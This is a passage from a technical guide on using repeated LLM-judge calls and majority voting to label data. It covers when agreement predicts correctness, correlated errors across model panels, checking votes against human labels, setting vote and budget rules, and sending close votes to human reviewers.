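A guaranteed improvement requires far more disagreement between calls. Under Liu's condition, three votes are sure to help a judge with 70% accuracy, whatever the mix of easy and hard items, if two calls disagree on more than 30% of items. None of the judges in the experiments met the condition for its accuracy, but voting still helped several of them.

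Those experiments used three small open models on two yes-or-no tasks: judging whether a sentence answers a question, and whether two questions mean the same thing. Each task had 8,192 items, with five calls per item. The accuracies of three-call and five-call votes fell within the predicted ranges for all 18 combinations of model, temperature and task, after allowing for sampling error. Qwen2.5-7B repeated its errors so consistently that five-call voting never improved its accuracy by more than 0.17 points.

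Raising the temperature can increase the gain from voting without making the final labels more accurate. When Liu raised the temperature of Llama 3.1 8B from 0.2 to 2.0 on the paired questions, five votes went from lowering accuracy by 0.06 points to raising it by 2.57. But single-call accuracy fell from 65.3% to 60.2%, so voting at the higher temperature was still less accurate than a single call at the lower one.

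Larger models can also gain little from voting. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), a study of legal documents, three-call voting changed the accuracy of four models by between −0.40 and +0.41 points on one set of items. Voting corrected some wrong answers and overruled some correct ones.

### How well agreement predicts correctness

Unanimous labels are usually more accurate than contested ones, but they can still include most of a judge's errors. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on finance exam questions and calculations from financial tables. They varied the questions instead of repeating identical calls. They used ten kinds of change, such as paraphrasing the question or reordering the options, and measured how consistent the answers were across three variants of each kind.

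| Consistency of the answers | Observations | Wrong answers | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or more | 20,792 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
| Below 0.8 | 2,378 | 801 | 33.7% |

Inconsistent answers were almost six times as likely to be wrong as consistent ones. But 60% of the errors were in the consistent group, because it contained about nine in ten observations. Keeping only the consistent answers would lower the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%. In 77.7% of the consistent errors, the model gave the same wrong answer to every variant, so repeating the question would probably not have exposed the mistake.

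*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) compared agreement between identical calls with whether the majority answer was correct. Fifty-three people on a graduate course each ran OpenAI models on assigned questions, collecting 50 answers to each. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, and AIME, a mathematics competition. The rank correlation between how many answers agreed and whether the majority was right ranged from 0.20 to 0.59, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

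Agreement between answers was the least reliable sign of a correct answer for GPT-4.1, the most consistent model. On GPQA, at least 80% of its answers agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority was wrong in 48% of those. GPT-4.1 mini reached that level of agreement in 62% of cases on the same questions, and its majority was wrong in 36% of those. For 28% of the questions, every person who ran GPT-4.1, each with their own prompt, got a wrong majority answer with that level of agreement.

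A smaller test of three Claude models, with only 48 questions and ten answers each, gave a similar result. Claude Opus 4.7 was the most consistent, but 36% of its high-agreement answers were wrong, compared with 20% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

These error rates are probably much higher than an analyst would see with a clear, simple criterion. GPQA questions are difficult by design, and Ding notes that a few may have the wrong official answer. Some of the agreement also came from the position of the options. When Ding shuffled them, GPT-4.1 mini's majority vote chose the same option text in every order on only 35% of questions.

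When questions are hard, voting can also make results worse on most of them while improving the average. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna drew 64 answers to each of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions from two small models.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of one answer | 34.2% | 27.3% |
| Accuracy of a 64-answer vote | 36.9% | 31.3% |
| Questions on which voting lowered accuracy | 56.6% | 65.7% |
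| Accuracy when at least 75% of answers agreed | 52.5% | 28.6% |

The average rose because the gains were larger than the losses. With four options, if a model picks the correct one 20% of the time, voting can lower its accuracy on that question by at most 20 percentage points. If it picks the correct one 40% of the time and splits its other answers evenly, voting can raise its accuracy by up to 60 points. Voting therefore helped slightly for an analyst who cares about overall accuracy. The harm matters more to someone who relies on individual labels, because when the model is usually wrong, voting makes its wrong answer look more certain.

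High agreement hardly helped to identify Llama's correct answers. Llama's accuracy was 28.6% on questions where at least three-quarters of its answers agreed, and 30.4% on those where fewer than half did. The high-agreement group had only 35 questions, and Llama's accuracy was close to the 25% expected from guessing, so Qwen's results are the better evidence.

Agreement was still useful for saving calls. Bahuguna tried accepting the majority of eight answers if at least 75% agreed, and otherwise voting over 64. The accuracy was within 0.2 points of the full vote's, using 63% of the answers for Qwen and 71% for Llama. Early agreement is good evidence that more votes would return the same label, whether or not that label is correct.

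### Do panels of different models avoid the problem?

If one model keeps making the same mistake, another model may not make it. Condorcet's jury theorem supports using a panel of models. If every judge is right more than half the time and their errors are independent, the accuracy of a majority vote approaches 100% as the panel grows. However, it is difficult to find judges whose errors are independent.

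Suppose a panel has three judges. Two are 70% accurate and always return the same label, and the third is 80% accurate. The first two always form a majority, so the panel is 70% accurate, less than the third judge alone. Each judge beats chance, but the agreement between the first two adds no information.

Statisticians often express such dependence as an effective number of judges. If $K$ judges' errors have an average correlation of $\rho$, their average is about as precise as that of

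$$K_{\text{eff}} = \frac{K}{1 + (K-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent ones. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth fewer than five. The dependence was stronger among the most accurate frontier models, including models from different companies. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that nine judges from seven model families were worth only about 2.2 independent votes on tests of whether one sentence follows from another.

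Other studies also found that models from different companies share errors. Zhang and colleagues counted 159 items on which GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were both consistently wrong, about 3.5 times as many as they would expect if the models' mistakes were independent. In Ding's comparison, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 questions and chose the same wrong option on ten of them, compared with about five expected by chance.

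The criterion itself may cause some shared errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* suggests that when the text of a criterion seems to point clearly to one answer, every judge gives that answer, and they are all wrong if the human label differs. Replacing one of the judges would not help then, but rewriting the criterion might.

Panels can still correct many mistakes. On RuVerBench, the errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by an average of only 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding. If overlap means the share of two judges' combined errors that both made, independent judges with similar scores would overlap by roughly 4% and 7%. These judges were far from independent, but most of their errors were not shared, and a majority vote could correct those.

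A panel of models may do no better than its best member. *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asked eight frontier models to predict which of two placements of an advertisement people would prefer, or whether they would call it a tie.

| | Ads marked as sponsored | Ads not marked |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the eight judges | 46.4% | 48.7% |
| Best single judge | 48.1% | 50.3% |
| Majority vote of all eight | 47.9% | 50.4% |
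| Small model trained on human preferences | 50.5% | 55.8% |

The panel matched the best judge and beat the average judge by about one and a half points, so a panel is a reasonable choice for someone who has no labels and cannot tell which judge is best. But Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, beat the panel after training on human answers. The task concerns preferences, so it has no correct labels of the kind RuVerBench has, and a different task could favour the panel more.

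A vote can also take dependence into account. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, fitted a model that adds a term for every pair of judges. With $v_j$ equal to 1 if judge $j$ votes yes and 0 otherwise, the rule returns yes when

$$b_0 + \sum_j a_j v_j + \sum_{j<k} b_{jk} v_j v_k \ge 0$$

The weight $a_j$ reflects how informative judge $j$ is. The weight $b_{jk}$ is negative when judges $j$ and $k$ have a stronger tendency to vote yes together on items whose correct label is no than on items whose correct label is yes, so their agreement counts for less.

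With six judges, this rule was 90% accurate at deciding whether a passage answered a question, while a simple majority was 80% accurate. On toxic comments the figures were 79% and 69%, and on summaries 68% and 60%. The fitting used no correct labels, but it used the judges' votes on 1,000 to 3,000 items per task. A model with this many weights could easily fit noise in a small dataset, and Balasubramanian and colleagues recommend checking its predictions on a small labelled sample. Hossain and colleagues likewise advise choosing the voting method on trusted examples before using it on new data.

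### Checking votes against human labels

Only a comparison with correct labels can reveal how often a consistent judge is wrong. The comparison must include unanimous items, because an analyst who checks only the contested ones could miss most of the errors.

1. Group the voted items by their final score. For first-to-3 with two labels, the groups are 3–0, 3–1 and 3–2.
2. Draw items at random from each group. If one label is rare, draw separately for each label as well.
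3. Have people label the items without seeing the votes or the judge's reasoning.
4. Calculate the error rate in each group, then weight the groups by their share of the whole dataset.

Suppose an analyst has voted on 1,000 replies and has 200 of them labelled by hand:

| Final score | Replies in the dataset | Replies checked | Errors found | Error rate | Estimated errors in the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
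| 3–0 | 800 | 100 | 6 | 6% | 48 |
| 3–1 | 120 | 50 | 10 | 20% | 24 |
| 3–2 | 80 | 50 | 20 | 40% | 32 |

The estimated error rate for the whole dataset is 10.4%. Dividing the 36 errors by the 200 checked replies would give 18%, which is too high because the sample contains a larger share of contested replies than the dataset does. Unanimous replies have the lowest error rate but account for 48 of the estimated 104 errors (46%). Those 48 would remain even if people reviewed every contested reply and corrected the wrong labels.

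The largest sample should come from the unanimous group, because its error rate applies to so many items. Even in a sample of 100, six errors are compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 13%. If the analyst found no errors in the 100 replies, the true rate could still be as high as 3.6%.

Human labels also contain mistakes. When Peng and colleagues compared the labels from one of RuVerBench's two annotator groups with the final labels, the group's balanced accuracy on the coding items was only 86.2%. Two people should therefore label each item independently and settle their differences by rechecking the evidence. Rechecking only the items where the human label differs from the judge's would overstate the judge's accuracy, because it could correct human mistakes that count against the judge but would miss items where both made the same mistake. If two labels are both defensible, the comparison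 should accept either.

The errors in the unanimous group are also the most useful to read. If the judge keeps approving replies that answer only one of two questions, the analyst can tell it to list each question and find its answer before giving a label. After revising the prompt, the analyst needs fresh replies with human labels to measure the new error rate.

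## Setting k, the cap and the budget for a whole dataset

In most datasets, a judge almost always gives the same answer on many items and is almost evenly split on a few. Extra votes change few labels in either group, so the value of a larger k depends mostly on how many items lie in between.

### A worked example with 10,000 replies

Suppose a company wants to label 10,000 customer-service replies as condescending or not. A call returns the modal label 98% of the time on 85% of the replies, 80% of the time on another 10%, and 55% of the time on the last 5%. Averaging the first-to-k formulas over this mix gives:

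| Rule | Replies given their modal label | Calls | Extra calls per additional modal label | Rerun agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call | 94.1% | 10,000 | – | 91.0% |
| First-to-2 | 96.7% | 20,900 | 41 | 95.5% |
| First-to-3 | 97.4% | 31,700 | 167 | 96.5% |
| First-to-4 | 97.7% | 42,500 | 330 | 97.0% |
| First-to-5 | 97.9% | 53,300 | 530 | 97.3% |

Each increase of k by one adds about 10,800 calls but corrects fewer labels than the one before. Five fixed votes per reply would give the same labels as first-to-3 and take 50,000 calls.

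Moving from first-to-2 to first-to-3 gives 65 more replies their modal label, and 46 of those are 80/20 replies. The 8,500 replies at 98% use four-fifths of the extra calls but account for only nine of the 65. After first-to-3, 262 replies still have the minority label. Of these, 203 are 55/45 replies, for which no practical k will reliably give the modal label.

The fourth column helps in choosing k. If a call costs half a cent, going from first-to-2 to first-to-3 costs about 80 cents per additional modal label, and going from first-to-3 to first-to-4 costs $1.65. First-to-2 is therefore enough for many jobs, and first-to-3 is reasonable when individual labels matter. Beyond that, the money is usually better spent paying people to read the contested replies.

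### Estimating the mix from a pilot

A pilot with ten calls on each of 200 replies gives a good idea of the mix. With the mix above, all ten calls would agree on about 141 replies. About 34 replies would split 9–1, ten would split 8–2, and 15 would split more evenly.

The counts for a single reply can be misleading. About five in six of the 34 replies with one dissenting call belong to the 98% group, although they look like 90/10 items.

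The ten pilot calls per reply can be used to estimate both rerun agreement and the number of calls a vote uses. The analyst runs first-to-3 on the first five calls and again on the last five, compares the two results, and records how many calls each vote used. Averaging over several random shuffles of the ten calls makes both estimates steadier. Testing first-to-4 in the same way requires 14 pilot calls per reply, because each vote can take seven.

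A pilot predicts the number of votes needed better than it predicts the quality of the labels. A random 200 replies would include ten 55/45 replies on average, but could easily include four or 16. That difference would change the estimated number of votes for first-to-3 by only about 1%, but the estimated share of modal labels by more than a percentage point.

### Setting the cap

With two labels, the cap on a first-to-3 vote matters only because some outputs are invalid. If 2% of outputs are invalid, a cap of five calls would leave about 39 of the 10,000 replies undecided, a cap of six about two, and a cap of seven almost certainly none. Raising the cap adds very few calls, since few replies reach it. Invalid outputs raise the total from 31,700 calls to about 32,400, and a budget should include a little more for failed requests.

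### When the goal is a rate

If a company only wants to know what share of its replies are condescending, labelling more replies is usually better than collecting more votes on those already labelled.

Let $\theta_i$ be the probability that a call on reply $i$ returns yes. The analyst draws $n$ replies at random from a large corpus, makes $m$ calls on each, and takes the share of all calls that return yes. The variance of that estimate is

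$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\operatorname{Var}(\theta_i) + \frac{E[\theta_i(1-\theta_i)]}{m}\right)$$

The first term comes from differences between replies and the second from variation between calls. Extra calls on the same replies shrink only the second term, while extra replies shrink both. With a fixed budget of $B = nm$ calls, the variance becomes

$$\frac{m\operatorname{Var}(\theta_i) + E[\theta_i(1-\theta_i)]}{B}$$

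which is smallest when $m = 1$.

In the worked example, suppose yes is the modal label for 10% of the replies in each group. With a budget of 3,000 calls, the standard error is 0.65 percentage points if the analyst labels 3,000 replies once each, and 0.98 points if they label 1,000 replies three times each.

Several calls per reply make sense when the replies themselves are expensive to obtain. If obtaining one costs as much as $c$ calls, the best number of calls per reply is

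$$m = \sqrt{\frac{c\,E[\theta_i(1-\theta_i)]}{\operatorname{Var}(\theta_i)}}$$

In the example, a reply would have to cost as much as 16 calls before three calls on each became the best choice.

Results from human annotation offer some support for spreading the budget. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) used some annotators' labels to predict how a whole panel would label the same material. In simulations, spreading labels across items beat concentrating them on fewer items at all 15 budget levels, and the difference was statistically significant at 14 of them.

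However, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that comparisons of two AI models could be more reproducible with fewer items and as many as 100 human responses on each. The findings probably differ because the studies measured different things. A comparison that depends on how people's answers are distributed within each item needs many more answers per item than a simple rate does.

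### Voting changes the rate it measures

Suppose the judge has a 20% chance of flagging each reply in a corpus on any call. The measured rate would be 20% with single calls, about 6% with first-to-3, and zero with a very large vote. All three figures are accurate, but they measure different things. Single calls measure how often the judge returns yes, a very large vote measures the share of replies for which yes is the most common label, and first-to-3 measures something in between.

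The effect is smaller in the worked example but still large enough to mislead. Single calls would label 14.8% of replies condescending, first-to-2 12.6% and first-to-3 12.1%, although yes is the modal label for only 10%. A company that switched from single calls to first-to-3 halfway through the year would see its measured rate fall by almost three points with no change in how its staff write. Anyone tracking a rate should therefore keep k, the judge and the prompt fixed.

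Any of these figures may differ from the rate that people would find, but a random sample with human labels can correct them. If single calls flag 60 of 400 sampled replies and people flag 44, the analyst subtracts four percentage points from the single-call rate for the whole corpus. The sample should be large enough to make that correction reasonably precise.

#### The case of CompOrca

*COMPORCA* (Glass and Miron, 2026) shows how much the rule can matter on a real dataset. Glass and Miron labelled all 4.2 million examples in OpenOrca, a public collection of requests and responses used to train chatbots, for noncompliance, meaning that the response withheld what the user had asked for. The judge, the open-weight model LongCat-2.0, made five passes over the collection with reasoning turned off, one at temperature 0 and four at 0.7.

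Each pass flagged between 2.68% and 3.18% of the examples, but only 1.28% received a flag from all five. Between 52% and 60% of each pass's flags were therefore not unanimous. Any two passes still agreed on at least 97.9% of examples, because noncompliance is rare.

Unanimity is a much stricter rule than a majority. If a judge flags an example on 80% of calls, it will flag it on all of five calls only a third of the time, and on all of ten only 11% of the time. The 1.28% would therefore have been lower with more passes.

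The rate estimated from human labels is higher than the rate from any of the passes. Glass and Miron labelled 450 examples: 150 that no pass had flagged, 150 that every pass had flagged, and 150 on which the passes had split. They found noncompliance in 2.7% of the examples no pass had flagged and in more than half of those only one pass had flagged. Weighting the results by the size of each group gives a rate of roughly 6% for the whole collection. But four examples account for over two-fifths of that estimate, so the true rate could easily be 4% or 9%.

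Majority voting did not improve agreement with the human labels either. On the 450 examples, the majority of five passes agreed 82.4% of the time, and the single pass at temperature 0 agreed 83.3%. The extra passes did identify doubtful examples, since agreement with the human labels was 92.0% where all five passes gave the same label. Glass and Miron conclude that repeated passes exclude unstable examples but do not improve the labels.

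Some of the flags also depend on how the judge interprets the criterion. A second judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, given the same prompt, agreed with only 19.5% of the unanimous noncompliance labels in a sample of 2,000. Most disagreements were over responses saying that the supplied text did not contain the answer. LongCat-2.0 usually treated these as withholding the answer, in line with the human annotators' guidelines, while the second judge usually treated them as compliant.

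The project made 21.2 million classifications. If the order of the passes had been random, first-to-3 would have reached the same majority labels with about 12.9 million, or 39% fewer. But it would not have shown which examples were unanimous over five passes, and that information was the project's main product.

### When the labels are for training

When labelling training data, the company can choose between more examples and cleaner labels. With about 31,700 calls, it could label 31,700 replies once, and 94.1% would receive their modal label, or it could label 10,000 replies by first-to-3, and 97.4% would. Single labels are worth trying first if unlabelled replies are plentiful, because scattered mistakes tend to matter less as a training set grows. If the company has only 10,000 replies, voting is the better use of the money. The company could settle the choice with a small test, training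 on both versions and comparing the results on human-labelled replies.

Research on search models gives some evidence for spreading a fixed budget over more items. *Training Dense Retrievers with Multiple Positive Passages* (2026) found that, for a fixed number of labels, a search model ranked results better when the labels covered more queries and marked fewer relevant passages for each. The analogy to repeated voting is loose, because the extra labels for a query marked new passages instead of repeating earlier judgements.

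A third option is to train only on unanimous labels. Keeping only the 3–0 results in the worked example would leave 8,649 replies, of which 54 would have the minority label. But most of the discarded replies are borderline, so the model would get few training examples that show where the boundary lies.

Filtering can also change a dataset unintentionally. In CompOrca, noncompliant responses averaged 216 characters and compliant ones 504, and noncompliance was 15 times as common among reading-comprehension tasks as among chain-of-thought tasks. Removing the flagged examples therefore raises the average response length and shifts the mix of tasks away from reading comprehension.

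### Spending more calls on contested items

First-to-3 uses almost as many calls on clear replies as on evenly split ones. Accepting two matching votes leaves more calls for the replies that need them. In the worked example, stopping at a lead of 2, with at most seven votes, gives 97.3% of replies their modal label and uses 22,400 calls. That percentage is almost as high as with first-to-3, and it takes 29% fewer calls.

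A two-stage rule does slightly better than first-to-3. The analyst makes two calls on every reply and accepts the label if they match. If they differ, the analyst keeps calling until one label has five votes. This rule gives 97.5% of replies their modal label and uses 24,400 calls. But accepting 2–0 makes it easier to miss a less common reading of the criterion, so both rules suit criteria that the analyst has already checked for such readings.

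#### How many calls a difficult item deserves

In *Optimal Self-Consistency for Efficient Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Feng, Alonso and Odonnat (2025) work out how to divide a fixed budget. They measure how far the modal label is ahead by

$$g = \left(\sqrt{p_1} - \sqrt{p_2}\right)^2$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities of the two leading answers. The chance that a vote of $x$ calls misses the modal label is then roughly $e^{-gx}$. One more call on an item reduces this chance by about $g e^{-gx}$. The best division makes that gain equal to the same value, $\lambda$, for every item that receives calls. Solving for $x$ gives

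$$x = \frac{\ln(g/\lambda)}{g} \quad \text{if } g \ge \lambda, \qquad x = 0 \quad \text{otherwise}$$

The formula gives harder items more calls up to a point, but it gives the hardest none, because those calls would do more good elsewhere. For the replies in the worked example, $g$ is 0.72 at 98%, 0.20 at 80% and 0.005 at 55%. With the budget of first-to-3, the formula assigns about three calls to each 98% reply, five to each 80% reply and none to the 55% replies, which begin to receive calls only when the budget exceeds about 7.7 calls per reply. In practice every reply needs at least one call, but by this formula dozens of votes on a near tie would gain little.

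Earlier work on human annotators reached a similar conclusion. In the simulations in *Statistical Decision Making for Optimal Budget Allocation in Crowd Labeling* (2014), ambiguous items generally received more labels than clear ones. But when the budget was small, the method gave fewer labels to the most ambiguous items and more to moderately ambiguous ones.

The formula assumes that the analyst knows each item's probabilities. Feng and colleagues therefore also propose Blend-ASC, which sends each new call to the question whose leading answer looks least certain. It ranks the questions by two measures of confidence. At first it relies mostly on the measure from Adaptive-Consistency, and later mostly on a measure with stronger long-run guarantees. On mathematics and science questions, Blend-ASC matched the error of 64-call votes with 6.8 times fewer calls on average at temperature 0.8, and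 3.1 times fewer at temperature 1.

Those savings apply only to questions where the model's most common answer was correct, since the test left out the others. They are also measured against a vote that uses a very large number of calls, so a company that would otherwise use first-to-3, at 3.2 calls per reply, could save much less.

*PETS* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method that can set a budget for each question as it arrives. The method uses a small training set to estimate how common each level of difficulty is, then makes four warm-up calls on each new question to estimate its level. When all the questions are available from the start, a second version selects which question to sample next after each call.

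On hard science questions with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, the second version needed 2,780 calls to match the 64-call majority answer on every question, while equal budgets needed 11,013. But with 2,780 calls, equal budgets matched 96% of the majority answers and reached 68.9% accuracy, compared with 69.7% for the second version. Most of the saving therefore came from the last 4% of questions. For a judge that needs only two or three calls on most items, the four warm-up calls alone would be more than the whole vote needs.

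### Sending close votes to people

The final scores from first-to-3 show which replies a person should read first. In the worked example:

| Final score | Replies | Replies given the minority label |
|---|---|---|
| 3–0 | 8,649 | 54 |
| 3–1 | 994 | 95 |
| 3–2 | 357 | 114 |

Reviewing the 357 replies that ended 3–2, under 4% of the dataset, would cover 43% of the minority labels. Adding the 3–1 replies would raise coverage to about 80% but almost quadruple the reading.

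*Towards Reliable LLM Grading Through Self-Consistency and Selective Human Review* (Korthals, Akrong and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on university coursework. Its procedure, SURE, had small OpenAI models score each student answer 20 times, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. SURE returned the most common score and sent the answer to a human grader if fewer than 70% of the calls gave that score. The data came from 46 students, 130 questions and five assignments. The researchers used the first assignment to choose the 70% threshold and the other four to test it.

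They then calculated each student's grade and checked whether it fell within the range the human graders had given. The ranges below cover the four test assignments.

| Judge | Grades in the human range, voting only | Grades in the human range, with review | Grading time saved by SURE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 2–15% | 20–72% | 42–59% |
| GPT-5 nano | 13–48% | 50–74% | 40–80% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 33–76% | 52–80% | 78–87% |
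| All three combined | 26–56% | 85–91% | 26–58% |

Voting alone was not good enough for grading. Even after 20 calls per model, the combined models gave one student a grade that was 3.2 points too low on a ten-point scale. With review, none of their grades was more than 0.4 points outside the human range.

The combined models did best because they disagreed more often when they were wrong, so the threshold sent more of their mistakes to a person. The single models often repeated the same wrong score. gpt-oss-20b saved the most time partly because many of its mistakes never reached a reviewer. An analyst therefore needs to set the threshold separately for each judge, using items with human labels.

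The results probably overstate the benefit of human review, because the researchers simulated it by substituting a score from one of the graders whose scores defined the range that counted as correct. The judges were also small models, and in a further test, Korthals and colleagues found signs that a large reasoning model such as GPT-5 might not need human review for this task.

Twenty calls per answer is a lot for deciding what to review. An analyst with a yes-or-no criterion can start by reviewing the 3–2 results from first-to-3 voting, which take no extra calls to find, and add a random sample of 3–0 results to look for answers that are unanimous but wrong.

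### What to report

Someone who receives the labels should be able to repeat the vote and see which labels won narrowly. Glass and Miron did this well by publishing the full prompt, the temperature of every pass, the rules for handling failed outputs, the number of calls and tokens, and the vote count for each example.

For the 10,000 replies, a complete report could contain the following:

| Detail | Example |
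|---|---|
| Judge | Exact model version, provider and dates of the run |
| Prompt | Full text, including the criterion and the permitted labels |
| Settings | Temperature 1, reasoning on, and the limits on output length and time |
| Rule | First-to-3, counting votes in the order the calls were launched |
| Cap | Seven calls per reply |
| Calls used | 32,355, of which 647 gave no valid label |
| Capped items | None; a person would have labelled any that reached the cap undecided |
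| Vote counts | 8,649 at 3–0, 994 at 3–1 and 357 at 3–2, with the votes for each reply in a separate column |
| Rerun agreement | 96.5% on 500 random replies voted on twice (95% interval 94.5% to 97.8%) |

Voting again on 500 replies takes about 1,600 calls, or 5% of the original number. If the dataset also comes with a corpus rate, the report should give both the voted rate and the rate from the first call on each reply, so readers can see how much the voting rule changes the figure.
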